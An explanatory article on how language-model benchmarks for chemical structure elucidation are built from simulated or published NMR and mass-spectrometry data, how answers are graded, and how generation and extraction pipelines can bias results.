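# Synthetic and authentic data in scientific benchmarks for language models

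## Solving a molecule from its spectra, and where the test data come from

Scientific benchmarks for language models are sets of test questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare models and judge what they can do. Some developers generate the data with software that simulates a measurement and computes the answer. Questions produced by software or by a language model are called synthetic items. Other developers use real measurements that laboratories have published. Questions built on real measurements are called authentic items, even if people have since edited or summarised the data.

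Software can easily generate any number of synthetic items, but it is unclear whether success on them shows that a model can reason about real experimental data. Chemistry is a good place to look because structure elucidation, the everyday task of working out which molecule produced a given set of spectra, has benchmarks built from both synthetic and real data. *NMRTrans* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution, reporting that methods relying on computed spectra lose a good deal of accuracy on measured ones. That remark concerns specialist programs, though, and a general language model may behave differently.

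### What the spectra record

A molecule's structure describes which atoms are bonded to which, while its molecular formula gives only the number of each kind of atom. C4H8O2, for example, has four carbons, eight hydrogens and two oxygens, and many different molecules share that formula. Chemists usually confirm a formula by high-resolution mass spectrometry (HRMS), which measures the mass of a charged form of the molecule precisely enough to rule out most other formulas. In one record from *MolQuest* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from journal data, the calculated mass is 214.0532 and the measured mass is 214.0531.

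The formula also yields the degree of unsaturation, which is the number of rings plus the number of extra bonds (one for a double bond, two for a triple). For a molecule of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen it is

(2C + 2 + N − H) / 2

where each letter stands for the number of those atoms. Oxygen does not enter. One question set by Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, whose ChemIQ benchmark uses simulated spectra, has the formula C19H19N3O3. The sum gives 12, the value the model worked out on its way to the right answer.

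Most of the remaining evidence comes from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). The chemist puts the sample in a strong magnet and records the radio frequencies at which its hydrogen nuclei (¹H) or carbon nuclei (¹³C) respond. Nearby electrons shield each nucleus a little, so the frequency depends on the atom's surroundings. A signal's position on the frequency scale is called its chemical shift, given in parts per million (ppm), and a neighbouring oxygen atom usually increases it. Every chemically distinct group of hydrogens gives its own signal (King, *1H NMR Spectroscopy for CHM 222L*). Integration measures the area under a signal, which is proportional to the number of hydrogens that produce it. The areas give only ratios, so the chemist needs the molecular formula to convert them into counts.

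Hydrogens on adjacent carbons also split each other's signals into several lines. Maricopa Community Colleges' *¹H NMR Spectra and Interpretation (Part II)* gives the rule that n neighbouring hydrogens produce n + 1 lines. A group with no such neighbours gives a singlet, and one, two or three neighbours give a doublet, a triplet or a quartet. The coupling constant, J, is the spacing between the lines in hertz. Two groups that split each other have the same J. In bromoethane, the example in JoVE's *Spin–Spin Coupling Constant*, it is 7.2 Hz for both the triplet and the quartet. Matching values of J therefore show which groups are next to each other.

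A peak list is a spectrum written out as text, with its shifts, splitting patterns, coupling constants and atom counts. The answer is usually text too, and can be written in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of characters. Letters stand for atoms, an equals sign for a double bond and parentheses for a branch. A molecule can have several valid SMILES strings because the writer may start from any atom. For example, CCOC(C)=O and CC(=O)OCC are the same compound. Grading software therefore converts strings to a single "canonical" form before comparing them.

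### A worked example: C4H8O2

*NMR-Challenge for LLMs* (Sharlin, Agbere and colleagues), a test drawn from a teaching website, lists the following hydrogen signals for a compound with the formula C4H8O2.

| Shift (ppm) | Splitting | Hydrogens | J (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07 | singlet | 3 | none |
| 4.14 | quartet | 2 | 7.14 |
| 1.28 | triplet | 3 | 7.16 |

The carbon spectrum has four signals, at 171.2, 60.42, 21.08 and 14.22 ppm.

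The formula gives a degree of unsaturation of (8 + 2 − 8) / 2 = 1, so the molecule has one ring or one double bond. The carbon signal at 171.2 ppm shows that it is the double bond of a carbonyl, a carbon double-bonded to oxygen. *NMR Chemical Shifts of Common Laboratory Solvents as Trace Impurities* (Gottlieb, Kotlyar and Nudelman, 1997) lists the carbonyl carbon near 207 ppm in acetone, a ketone, but at 176 ppm in acetic acid. A value near 171 suggests that the carbonyl carbon is also bonded to a second oxygen or a nitrogen. The formula has no nitrogen, so the compound is a carboxylic acid or an ester. An acid would need a hydrogen on its oxygen, but the three hydrogen signals are consistent with all eight hydrogens being on carbon, so the compound is an ester.

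The two-hydrogen quartet and three-hydrogen triplet come from an ethyl group, CH3CH2, bonded to an atom that carries no hydrogen. *1H NMR Spectroscopy* (Jamison, 2006) lists this pattern as the group's signature. The nearly equal coupling constants confirm that the CH2 and CH3 are neighbours. The singlet comes from a methyl group, CH3, with no hydrogen on the atom next to it.

A methyl, a carbonyl, an oxygen and an ethyl use up every atom in the formula. They fit together as an ester in just two ways:

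- CH3–C(=O)–O–CH2CH3, ethyl acetate
- CH3–O–C(=O)–CH2CH3, methyl propanoate

Both candidates have the same formula, and so the same degree of unsaturation. Both give three hydrogen signals with the same areas and splitting, and four carbon signals. Only the chemical shifts distinguish them. Gottlieb and colleagues' tables list a CH2 next to oxygen at 3.48 ppm (in diethyl ether) and a CH2 next to a carbonyl at 2.46 ppm (in ethyl methyl ketone). The quartet at 4.14 ppm therefore comes from a CH2 next to oxygen, and the compound is ethyl acetate. The singlet is consistent with this, since a methyl on a carbonyl appears at 2.14 ppm in the same ketone and a methyl on oxygen at 3.22 ppm in tert-butyl methyl ether.

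Sharlin and colleagues found that students and language models both tend to go wrong at that last step, getting esters the wrong way round. Ethyl acetate is easy to orient because the two candidate positions for the CH2 give shifts more than 1 ppm apart, while changing the solvent moves the signal only between 3.89 and 4.14 ppm in Gottlieb and colleagues' data. Rival structures for a larger molecule can have much closer shifts, so small errors begin to matter. Solving ethyl acetate is also weak evidence of reasoning because a model may recognise the signals. The compound is such a common contaminant that standard tables list them, including the one in CSB/SJU's *Structure & Reactivity*.

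The one-dimensional spectra used here are not enough on their own to solve larger molecules. For these, chemists add high-resolution mass spectrometry (HRMS) and two-dimensional NMR, which links signals from atoms a few bonds apart (*Pushing the limits of one-dimensional NMR spectroscopy for automated structure elucidation*, 2025).

### From simulated to measured data

The data for such a question can be simulated, measured on a spectrometer, or produced by a process between the two. To make a simulated peak list, a program takes a known structure and predicts the signals it should give, without any measurement of a sample. The results can be very clean. In the C19H19N3O3 question from Runcie and colleagues, one hydrogen has three coupling constants, the smallest 0.51 Hz, and every carbon signal shown comes with an atom count. Han and colleagues object that simulated data lack noise, overlapping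 peaks, complex coupling and systematic errors in peak position.

At the other end is the raw measured spectrum, a continuous curve. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NMRGym*, a large collection of measured NMR data, model the curve as

x(δ) = Σₙ Σₖ Iₙₖ · L(δ; μₙₖ, λₙ) + ξ(δ)

Here δ is the position on the ppm scale, n runs over the nuclei and k over the lines into which coupling splits each signal. Each line has a height I, a centre μ and a bell-like shape L of half-width λ, and ξ is random noise. The CH2 of ethyl acetate contributes four lines, with intensities of 1:3:3:1. A measured spectrum also contains peaks that don't come from the compound. In deuterated chloroform, a common NMR solvent, leftover ordinary chloroform appears at 7.26 ppm and water at 1.56 ppm. Spectra in raw format may still be simulated. The program in *Atomic Diffusion Models for Small Molecule Structure Elucidation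 from NMR Spectra* (2025) reads raw spectra, and the large dataset of them built for the paper is simulated.

The peak list that software extracts from a measured curve lies between these ends. Sharlin and colleagues made theirs with a commercial program, Mnova, which marks where each signal begins and ends, measures its area and names its splitting pattern. Their ethyl acetate data still show traces of measurement. The area of the CH2 signal is 2.05 rather than exactly 2, and a single coupling is listed as 7.14 Hz on one side and 7.16 Hz on the other. Extraction also adds errors. The program lists hydrogen counts of 1, 5, 2 and 5 for the four carbon signals, although each signal comes from one carbon atom. It got these numbers by converting peak areas into whole numbers, but areas in a routine carbon spectrum do not count atoms, so a solver who took the column literally would be badly misled.

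A chemist who already knew, or firmly expected, the structure wrote the peak list in a journal's supporting information, the file of experimental details published with a paper. That chemist leaves out the solvent peaks, gives hydrogen counts as whole numbers and describes a crowded region as a range marked "m", for multiplet. The resulting list is tidier than the measured curve but vaguer than a simulated list. One MolQuest record, for a compound with nine carbons, gives two of its four hydrogen signals only as ranges, and lists seven carbon shifts without saying which of them stand for two atoms. The list comes from a real measurement but already includes some interpretation, since hydrogen counts that add up to the formula are partly the chemist's conclusion.

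Chemists in a laboratory usually also know which starting materials they used. *NMR-Solver* (2025) presents roughly 450 test cases, curated from journal articles, that include the key starting materials along with the measured spectra. *Context-Aware Automated NMR Structure Elucidation* (2026) describes a way to train a model to use such precursors. A benchmark that withholds them sets a harder problem than the chemist had, even if its spectra are authentic.

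Developers may also remove information from measured data after collecting them. Fang and colleagues drop the coupling constants and list each hydrogen shift once per hydrogen. Ethyl acetate would be listed as 1.28 three times, 2.07 three times and 4.14 twice. This format omits the triplet and quartet that identify the ethyl group, though a simulated peak list would have kept them.

"Synthetic" and "authentic" are therefore the ends of a range, and readers cannot judge from the label alone how hard or lifelike an item is. Researchers also disagree about which label applies. Han and colleagues write that NMR-Challenge relies on synthetic data, while Sharlin and colleagues describe its spectra as experimental. The second account is more credible, because Sharlin's group includes the three chemists who wrote the earlier article about the website, and because a simulator would not be expected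 to print two different values for one coupling.

### How graders score an answer

Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is the same molecule as the reference. Graders usually check this by comparing canonical SMILES. If the reference is ethyl acetate, an answer of methyl propanoate, its isomer, scores zero. The details vary between papers. In the question with the formula C19H19N3O3, Runcie and colleagues tell the model to leave out stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space. Sharlin and colleagues ask for a chemical name and convert it to SMILES themselves. They accept the answer if the name or the SMILES matches the reference, or if the similarity between the two molecules is near perfect.

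Some programs return a ranked list of candidates. Top-k accuracy is the share of questions for which the right molecule is among the first k, so top-1 accuracy is exact match on the first choice alone. For M questions,

Acc@k = (number of questions with the reference among the first k candidates) / M

Tanimoto similarity gives partial credit. Software turns each molecule into a fingerprint, a long row of ones and zeros in which a one marks the presence of some small pattern of atoms. If the reference has a ones, the answer has b ones, and c of them coincide, then

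T = c / (a + b − c)

With a = 20, b = 24 and c = 16, the similarity is 16 / 28, or about 0.57. The score runs from 0 to 1, and its average can be high even when most answers are wrong. Fang and colleagues tested the program NMRMind with the molecular formula supplied. Its top-1 accuracy was 15.49% and its top-10 accuracy was 34.03%, but the mean similarity of its first choices was 65.51%. Two different molecules can even score 1, because molecules that differ only in their arrangement in space can share a fingerprint. Han and colleagues average the similarity over wrong answers only, so their figures are not comparable with an average over all answers.

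Formula agreement, which Han and colleagues call formula conservation, is the share of answers with the same molecular formula as the reference. It catches a basic error that anyone could find by counting the atoms in the proposed structure. It does not show that the structure is right, since an incorrect isomer such as methyl propanoate also passes.

Calibration error compares a model's stated confidence with its record. If a model says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets fifty right, the gap is 30 percentage points. Han and colleagues report a root-mean-square version. The usual calculation sorts the N answers into bins by stated confidence and takes

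√[ Σ (n/N) · (accuracy − mean confidence)² ]

over the bins, where n is the number of answers in a bin. Low values are better. A model can be well calibrated and still be wrong most of the time, provided it says so.

### Three claims a synthetic score might support

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of simulated spectra. A reader might conclude that it will solve about 90% of real ones, or that it is better than another model that solved 80%. A developer might conclude from its failures that it lacks a particular skill. Any of these conclusions could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

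A claim about the success rate requires measured spectra from the kind of problem the model will face in use, along with the side information its users would have. The cleanest way to measure the effect of simulation is a paired test, which gives the same model the same molecules with simulated and with measured data. Comparing scores across two unrelated benchmarks mixes in other differences. The ChemIQ questions that use only one-dimensional spectra have at most ten atoms other than hydrogen, and a molecule of that size typically weighs around 140 daltons. MolQuest's compounds range from 150 to 500 daltons, so a lower score on MolQuest might be due to the size of the molecules rather than the realism of the data.

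A synthetic benchmark can rank models correctly even if their scores are much lower on measured data, as long as the scores fall by similar amounts. If one model went from 90% to 50% and another from 80% to 45%, the synthetic benchmark would have put them in the right order while overestimating both success rates by a wide margin. To check whether the order holds, someone has to run many models on both simulated and measured data and compare the two rankings. The order could well change if, say, one of the models had trained on output from the simulator used for the benchmark. Rankings from small tests are also less certain. On NMR-Challenge, which has 115 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

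Generated questions have their clearest advantage in diagnosing a missing skill, because the developer can change one thing and keep everything else the same. Runcie and colleagues generated their questions by algorithm partly to probe failure modes. In one test, they asked models for the shortest path between two atoms, first using canonical SMILES and then using strings with the atoms in random order. The performance of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by about 40%. The underlying task was the same, so the drop probably came from how the model processes the notation. This kind of experiment works without lifelike data as long as only one thing changes, but separate evidence is needed to show that the weakness limits the model on real spectra. The simulated data must also contain the difficulty being tested. For example, a developer cannot use a peak list with no overlapping signals to find out that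 a model is unable to separate them.

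## How synthetic questions are generated

Runcie and colleagues wrote scripts that produced all 816 questions in ChemIQ. The scripts generally choose molecules, compute the answer, fill in a prompt and check the model's reply. In 720 of the questions, the model has to count carbon atoms or rings, find the shortest path between two atoms, match two notations for the same molecule, name a compound, give the product of a reaction, or predict a value from a small table of data. The other 96 involve spectra, and for these, prediction software also supplies the measurements.

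### Choosing molecules and computing answers

Most of the molecules come from ZINC, a public database of drug-like compounds. Runcie and colleagues removed molecules with charged atoms, rare ring systems or more than 30 heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen), which left 141,562. They then sampled evenly across the features they expected to make a question hard. They took three molecules for each path length from 3 to 20 bonds for the path questions, and two molecules for each carbon count from 3 to 27 for the carbon-counting questions. A purely random sample would have contained few extreme cases.

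RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, computes most of the answers. For a path question, the script attaches a marker atom at two random positions, and RDKit finds the shortest path between them. For a reaction question, the script inserts random side groups into a template for one of nine textbook reactions, and the template gives both the starting materials and the product. Nobody solves the questions by hand, so the answer key contains no human slips.

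An answer key can be correct without being the only correct answer. Runcie and colleagues dealt with this in the atom-mapping questions, where a model receives two SMILES strings for one molecule and must match each atom in one string to its counterpart in the other. A symmetrical molecule would allow several right answers, so the script discards any molecule that it can map onto itself in more than one way. The paper describes no comparable check for the spectral questions, where a structure other than the one that generated the spectrum might fit it equally well.

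Each prompt ends with an instruction such as "Only write the SMILES string. Do not write any comments." A script then compares the reply with the answer key. When the answer is a chemical name, the script accepts any name that the program OPSIN converts into the right structure, whereas earlier benchmarks required one standard name. With automatic checking, a model can lose marks for formatting. DeepSeek R1 often ignored the requested format and scored 23.5% overall. After Runcie and colleagues wrote a parser to extract the intended answers, the same replies scored 50.2%.

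### The two sets of simulated spectra

The 46 smaller molecules, which have at most ten heavy atoms, come from the supplementary information of *A framework for automated structure elucidation from routine NMR spectra* (Huang et al., 2021), which introduced a neural network that ranks candidate structures. Runcie and colleagues picked 23 molecules whose structures the network had ranked first and 23 whose structures it had not, so its accuracy on this set is 50% by construction. The network used experimental spectra, but the language models received spectra simulated on the website nmrdb.org. The 50% is therefore a poor baseline for the language models. A molecule that the network misidentified because of something in its measured spectrum might be easy to identify from a simulated one.

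One of these questions has the formula C6H14N2O and the answer CC(=O)NCCCCN, an amide with an amine at the far end of its chain. Its hydrogen list includes a crowded region of four hydrogens from 1.40 to 1.64 ppm. A published list might give only that range, but the simulated one also gives the two signals inside it, at 1.47 and 1.58 ppm, each with its splitting pattern and coupling constants, because the program calculated them separately before adding them together. The list accounts for only 11 of the 14 hydrogens in the formula because it omits the three on nitrogen. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly attributed the gap to hydrogens that exchange with their surroundings and often fail to appear.

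The other 50 molecules come from ZINC and have up to 30 heavy atoms, with five from each of ten size bands. Runcie and colleagues simulated their spectra with NMRium, a web tool for processing and teaching NMR (Patiny, Musallam and colleagues, 2024). These questions add three two-dimensional spectra to the usual hydrogen and carbon lists. COSY links hydrogens that split each other's signals, HSQC links each hydrogen to the carbon that carries it, and HMBC links hydrogens to carbons a few bonds away.

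The HMBC list in the C19H19N3O3 question has 38 entries, which cover every pair of a carbon-bound hydrogen and a carbon two or three bonds apart in the structure, and no other pairs. In a real HMBC spectrum, some links are too weak to see. The shifts in the two-dimensional lists also match those in the one-dimensional lists to the last digit. Two hydrogen signals, at 7.60 and 7.63 ppm, are so close that a chemist reading a plot could confuse their links, but a solver with the text can tell them apart by matching numbers.

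### How the programs predict chemical shifts

nmrdb.org and NMRium now share a prediction service. Its documentation, *Add NMR prediction to your own website*, lists a program called Spinus as the default for hydrogen and a method based on HOSE codes as the default for carbon. The defaults may have been different when Runcie and colleagues generated their questions in 2025.

A HOSE code (Hierarchically Ordered Spherical Description of Environment) describes an atom's surroundings shell by shell. Around the carbonyl carbon of ethyl acetate, for example, the nearest shell holds one carbon and two oxygens, as it does in most acids and esters. The next shell adds the CH2 beyond the oxygen, which rules out the acids. Chemaxon, a chemistry software company, describes shift prediction as a search in a database that pairs codes with experimental shifts. Atoms with the same code should have similar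 shifts, and the similarity grows with the radius over which the codes agree.

Spinus is a neural network trained on examples to convert a numerical description of a hydrogen's surroundings into a shift. It also predicts coupling constants. Kuhn, in *Historical NMR shift predictions and bibliography*, lists an early network of this type from 2002, co-written by one of the developers of nmrdb.org's hydrogen predictor. It was trained on 120 organic molecules and had an average error of 0.25 ppm on 259 others. The service's documentation does not give the training data of the current version, and Patiny and colleagues do not describe a predictor. The open database nmrshiftdb2, used to train many of the methods in Kuhn's list, holds about 70,000 measured spectra and nearly 400,000 calculated ones.

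Kuhn's figures give a rough idea of how far simulated shifts are from measured ones. A HOSE method tested on nmrshiftdb2 in 2019 had average errors of 0.29 ppm for hydrogen and 3.52 ppm for carbon. A neural network from January 2026 reduced these to 0.17 and 0.93 ppm on the same database. Kuhn warns that such numbers depend heavily on the choice of training and test molecules. Even an error of 0.93 ppm is larger than some of the gaps in the C19H19N3O3 question, where two carbons are at 129 and 128.9 ppm and another two are at 115.6 and 115.2. Those signals could easily come in a different order in the real compound.

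### Does a simulator suit a model that learned the same rules?

Prediction errors of this kind are systematic. A HOSE table gives the same shift to every carbon with the same code, so it repeats the same error. A language model was probably trained on many textbook tables that summarise the same regularities, and perhaps on simulator output too. It could therefore be solving simulated spectra by applying the simulator's rules in reverse. A high score would then show mainly that the two sets of rules match, and would be weak evidence about real spectra, in which the solvent, the folded shape of the molecule and other influences move signals away from their textbook positions.

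This circularity argument is plausible, but there are two objections to its simplest version. The rules summarise real measurements, and chemists use them on real spectra every day, so a model that has learned them has a useful skill. A simulator's errors can also make a question harder. In the C6H14N2O question, the predicted shift of the amide carbonyl is 179.7 ppm, which is high for an amide, and o3-mini first assigned it to an acid carbonyl. It rejected that assignment only because the formula has a single oxygen. A model that learned from measured spectra could do worse on a poor simulation than on a real spectrum.

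No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect in a general language model. Runcie and colleagues report no run on measured data. *NMR-Solver* covers both simulated and experimental spectra, but it is a specialist program that matches spectra and optimises fragments, so its results do not settle the question for language models.

The 46 small molecules would be a convenient place to start, since Huang and colleagues' network had already used experimental spectra. A tester could give one model three peak lists for each molecule: the measured one, the one from nmrdb.org, and one from a quantum-chemical calculation, which derives shifts from the molecule's electrons rather than from a table of past measurements. If the model did well only on the nmrdb.org lists, shared rules would be the likely reason. If it did equally well on both simulated lists and worse on the measured one,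 the better explanation would be that simulated data are clean.

### What a generator can control

The non-spectral questions avoid this problem because they contain no measurements to imitate. A molecule has a certain number of rings whether or not anyone has made it. Runcie and colleagues' results below show the percentage of correct answers for three models. GPT-4o answers without extended reasoning, while the other two reason at length first.

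| Task | SMILES form | Questions | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting carbons | mixed | 50 | 4.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Counting rings | mixed | 48 | 45.8 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Shortest path | canonical | 54 | 11.1 | 88.9 | 66.7 |
| Shortest path | random | 54 | 5.6 | 55.6 | 51.9 |
| Atom mapping | semi-canonical | 92 | 0.0 | 62.0 | 56.5 |
| Atom mapping | random | 92 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
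| Naming | canonical | 100 | 0.0 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| Naming | random | 100 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 10.0 |
| Reaction product | canonical | 45 | 17.8 | 55.6 | 53.3 |
| Reaction product | random | 45 | 6.7 | 64.4 | 37.8 |

Developers can use a generator to investigate a weak result. To find out why models named so few molecules correctly, Runcie and colleagues built two further sets. In one, the script attached six different functional groups to a benzene ring, and o3-mini at its highest setting named 83% of the molecules correctly. In the other, the script placed three halogen atoms on various ring systems, so that the main difficulty was numbering the positions. The model named every benzene and pyridine correctly but only 40% of the naphthalenes and 25% of the quinolines, which both have two fused rings.

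The shortest-path result shows that a generator can also introduce a shortcut. At its highest setting, o3-mini answered 48 of the 54 questions correctly with canonical SMILES and 30 with random SMILES, a drop of about 40%. Its naming score barely changed with random strings and its reaction-product score rose, so the drop was probably not caused by a general inability to read unfamiliar strings. Runcie and colleagues point out that the canonical strings in the path questions always begin at one of the two marker atoms. The position of the other marker in the string is then a fair guide to the distance, and random strings remove that clue. Part of the canonical score may therefore reflect counting along the string, which requires little understanding of the molecule.

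OpenAI's GPT-5 largely overcame this weakness. Blopig's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, a 2025 post by ChemIQ's lead author, reports that the model made one mistake across the 108 path questions, scored 70.2% overall and was close to perfect in four of the eight categories. When a category becomes too easy, the same scripts can generate harder questions, and new questions also make it harder for a model to succeed from memory.

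### MolecularIQ

Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) built *MolecularIQ*, a larger generated benchmark with 5,111 questions on 849 molecules from the public database PubChem, again with answers from RDKit. They argue that many of ChemIQ's tasks mainly test whether a model can read SMILES, and that models have already saturated these tasks. GPT-5's results support the claim of saturation for half of ChemIQ's categories, but not for the spectral questions, where it still failed on most of the larger molecules.

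MolecularIQ independently varies the complexity of the molecule, the form of the SMILES string, and the number of tasks in one prompt (one, two, three or five). It also pairs most counting questions with a question that requires the positions of the atoms. A model might guess that a molecule has two rings, but is unlikely to guess which atoms form them. A third type of question requires the model to write a molecule that meets given conditions.

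Bartmann and colleagues tested 38 models with public weights, so their results do not cover the leading commercial systems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, with 47.5% overall, 46.8% on counting and 42.5% on locating atoms. The small gap between its counting and locating scores suggests that it got most of its correct counts by finding the right atoms. All ten of the best models were less accurate when the strings were random or spelled out the alternating double bonds of aromatic rings. Typically, 80% to 90% of the top models' answers were validly formatted, so most of their failures were wrong answers rather than formatting errors, unlike DeepSeek R1's failures on ChemIQ.

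Bartmann and colleagues' conclusion that combining tasks helps models is less convincing. They base it on the top models beating pⁿ, the probability of solving n independent tasks together when each is solved with probability p. But tasks about the same molecule are not independent. If a model gets everything right on half of the molecules and everything wrong on the rest, p is 0.5 and it solves two tasks together half of the time, twice the predicted 0.25, even though combining them has not helped. The paper's direct comparison of matched questions is better evidence, and most results stayed the same in that comparison.

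Two benchmarks can rank models differently even when both consist of generated questions. On ml-jku's *ChemSets Leaderboard*, an older table from the group behind MolecularIQ, Qwen3-Think-235B beats GPT-OSS 20B on ChemIQ by 65.5% to 47.4%, but GPT-OSS 20B is slightly ahead on SymMolic, by 51.1% to 50.1%. MolecularIQ contains no measurements. Bartmann and colleagues limited it to questions that software can answer exactly, which excludes solubility, biological activity, reaction outcomes and spectra.

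### Adding noise to generated data

Developers can try to make synthetic data more lifelike by adding noise. Runcie and colleagues did so in ChemIQ's Free-Wilson questions, which assume that each substituent (an atom or group attached to a fixed core) adds a set amount to a compound's score. Each of three positions carries fluorine, chlorine or bromine. The script gives each halogen at each position a random whole number between 50 and 250, and a compound's score is the sum of its three numbers. The model receives seven compounds with their scores and must predict the score of an eighth.

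Seven are just enough. One compound serves as the starting point, and six differences, two for each position, describe all the others. In an example from the paper, the known compounds have these scores:

| Compound | Position A | Position B | Position C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Br | Br | F | 478 |
| 1 | Br | F | Cl | 279 |
| 2 | Cl | Br | Cl | 505 |
| 3 | F | Br | Cl | 634 |
| 4 | Br | Br | Br | 522 |
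| 5 | F | F | Br | 539 |
| 6 | Br | Cl | F | 346 |

The unknown has F, Cl and Br. Compounds 0 and 6 differ only at position B, so replacing bromine with chlorine there changes the score by 346 − 478 = −132. Compounds 1, 3, 4 and 5 together give the effect of replacing bromine with fluorine at position A:

(634 + 539 − 279 − 522) / 2 = 186

Starting from compound 4, the prediction is 522 + 186 − 132 = 576, which is the right answer.

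In the noisy version, the script adds a random error with a variance of 2 to each score. All the reasoning models still scored 95–100% on 20 questions at their highest settings. Runcie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may be able to analyse more complex experimental data, but the noise is too small for the result to support that reading much. A variance of 2 means a typical error of √2, or about 1.4. Compound scores run from 150 to 750, and two values drawn at random between 50 and 250 differ by about 67 on average. The typical error is therefore only about 2% of the differences the model has to detect.

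The marking also allows for the noise. The script accepts any answer within

ŷ ± 1.96 √[ σ² (1 + xᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹x) ]

where ŷ is the prediction from the noisy scores, σ² is the variance of the noise, A records which halogens the known compounds carry and x those of the unknown. In the example above, the term xᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹x comes to 3. With σ² = 2 the margin would be 1.96 × √8, or about 5.5, on either side. A model that ignored the noise and solved the equations as if the scores were exact would land on ŷ itself, in the middle of the accepted range.

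The noisy questions are easier for a model that cannot solve the equations, because answers close to the correct one are accepted. GPT-4o answered none of the 20 exact questions correctly but three of the 20 noisy ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a small reasoning budget answered none of the exact questions and five of the noisy ones. A harder test would make the errors about as large as the differences between substituents and supply more compounds than the minimum, so that the model had to average out the errors or spot a bad measurement. It could also include substituents that affect one another, since contributions in real compounds are not always additive.

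## How supporting information is turned into test questions

Authentic items begin as paragraphs that chemists wrote for other chemists. A research group that reports a new compound publishes measurements to support the structure it claims, usually in the supporting information (SI) and sometimes in the article itself. To turn such a paragraph into a question, a developer has to find it, separate the evidence from the answer and check that the two agree. Any of these steps can introduce mistakes, and the checks can also remove the compounds that make real data hard.

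### What a compound entry contains

An entry usually opens with the compound's name, appearance and yield, and then lists its spectra. *NMRExtractor* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one for 2,6-dimethoxy-4-vinylphenol, a yellow oil with a yield of 94%. The entry lists eight infrared absorptions, which come from vibrating bonds, and then six hydrogen signals, measured in deuterated chloroform on a 600 MHz instrument. The last column below shows which atoms produce each signal and is not part of the entry.

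| Shift (ppm) | Splitting | Hydrogens | J (Hz) | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.65 | singlet | 2 | none | ring |
| 6.61 | doublet of doublets | 1 | 17.5, 10.9 | CH of the vinyl group |
| 5.60 | doublet | 1 | 17.5 | CH2 of the vinyl group |
| 5.56 | singlet | 1 | none | OH |
| 5.15 | doublet | 1 | 10.8 | CH2 of the vinyl group |
| 3.90 | singlet | 6 | none | two OCH3 groups |

The hydrogens add up to 12, matching the formula C10H12O3. The carbon list has seven shifts for ten carbons because the molecule is symmetrical and three of the signals come from two carbons each. The entry does not mark which three. As in the ethyl acetate data, one coupling has two values, 10.9 and 10.8 Hz. One carbon shift has one decimal place, while the others have two.

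Many entries also have a line of high-resolution mass data. The American Chemical Society's style guide recommends listing the ion, its formula, the calculated mass and the found mass. Christmann (2024), in *What I Learned from Analyzing Accurate Mass Data*, quotes the guide's example, a molecule with a sodium ion attached. Its formula is C13H17NO3Na, its calculated mass is 258.1101 and its found mass is 258.1074. Christmann's checking program flags this example because the two masses differ by about 10.5 parts per million, and the program's limit is 10.

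The question should also name the solvent, because the solvent affects where the signals appear. In *From Human Labels to Literature*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a shift-prediction program on published spectra, with and without the solvent's name. For compounds in deuterated DMSO, a common alternative to chloroform, including the name reduced the average hydrogen error from 0.124 to 0.066 ppm. It made little difference for chloroform, the solvent used for the hydrogen spectra of about nine in ten test molecules. Leaving out the solvent therefore mainly harms questions about spectra recorded in less common solvents.

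SI files often also contain pictures of the spectra, some with the molecule's structure drawn on them. When Yang and colleagues built their own collection from SI files, they used an object-detection program to white out these drawings, because a model trained on the pictures could otherwise have read the answer from the drawing.

### MolQuest's pipeline

Han and colleagues at Alibaba published MolQuest in March 2026. Its questions come from journals including the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*, *Chemical Science* and *Nature*. They kept only compounds that the original authors described as newly made and that had both a hydrogen and a carbon spectrum. They left out polymers and organometallic complexes.

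Three language-model agents extract the data. The Segmenter cuts the text of each PDF into passages about single compounds, the Spectroscopist copies the name and spectral data into a structured record, and the Judge looks for errors. Other software then converts the compound's name into a SMILES string by looking it up in PubChem or running OPSIN. The developers do not let a language model write the SMILES string because it might invent a structure.

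RDKit computes the formula and molecular weight from the SMILES. Another language model compares these with the spectra, for instance by adding up the hydrogens in the peak list and checking the total against the formula. If it finds a contradiction, it flags the record, and a chemist checks the record against the original text and corrects it. This process produces 530 questions. A model being tested can receive all the data for a question at once or request the spectra one at a time.

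The formula and weight given to the model are therefore computed from the answer. This does little harm, because a good mass measurement would normally lead to the same formula, but it removes any uncertainty about the formula that a chemist might have had.

Han and colleagues list four kinds of error that language models made during extraction and that people had to correct:

- **Exchangeable hydrogens.** Hydrogens in OH and carboxylic acid groups are often missing from a spectrum, and the models misinterpreted the gap.
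- **Atom counts.** The models miscounted atoms when reading SMILES strings.
- **False alarms.** They flagged correct peaks whose shifts were slightly different from what they expected.
- **Adducts.** They confused the mass of the molecule with the mass of the ion that the instrument detects.

MolQuest's record for C9H8O3S shows how the last error can arise. The molecular weight is 196.2, but the mass line gives 214.05 because the ion includes an ammonium group, which adds 18. A checker that overlooks the label [M+NH4]+ will mistake the difference for a contradiction.

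All four are errors of judgement about data that the models had copied, not copying errors such as a misread digit or a shift taken from the neighbouring compound. Copying errors may have been rare, but they would also have been hard to notice, because a chemist reviews only the flagged records. If a model copied 3.53 as 3.35, for example, the hydrogen count would still be right. Han and colleagues do not report how many records they extracted, flagged or corrected, and they do not describe checking a random sample of the unflagged ones. The share of faulty questions among the 530 is therefore unknown.

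Other groups rely less on a language model for this work. Yang and colleagues use a language model to find the passage and strict pattern-matching rules to read the numbers. Wang and colleagues let a model extract the numbers, then run a simple program to check that the shifts appear in the same order in the source paragraph. Either method would catch a transposed digit. RDKit should also be used to count atoms, since it does so exactly.

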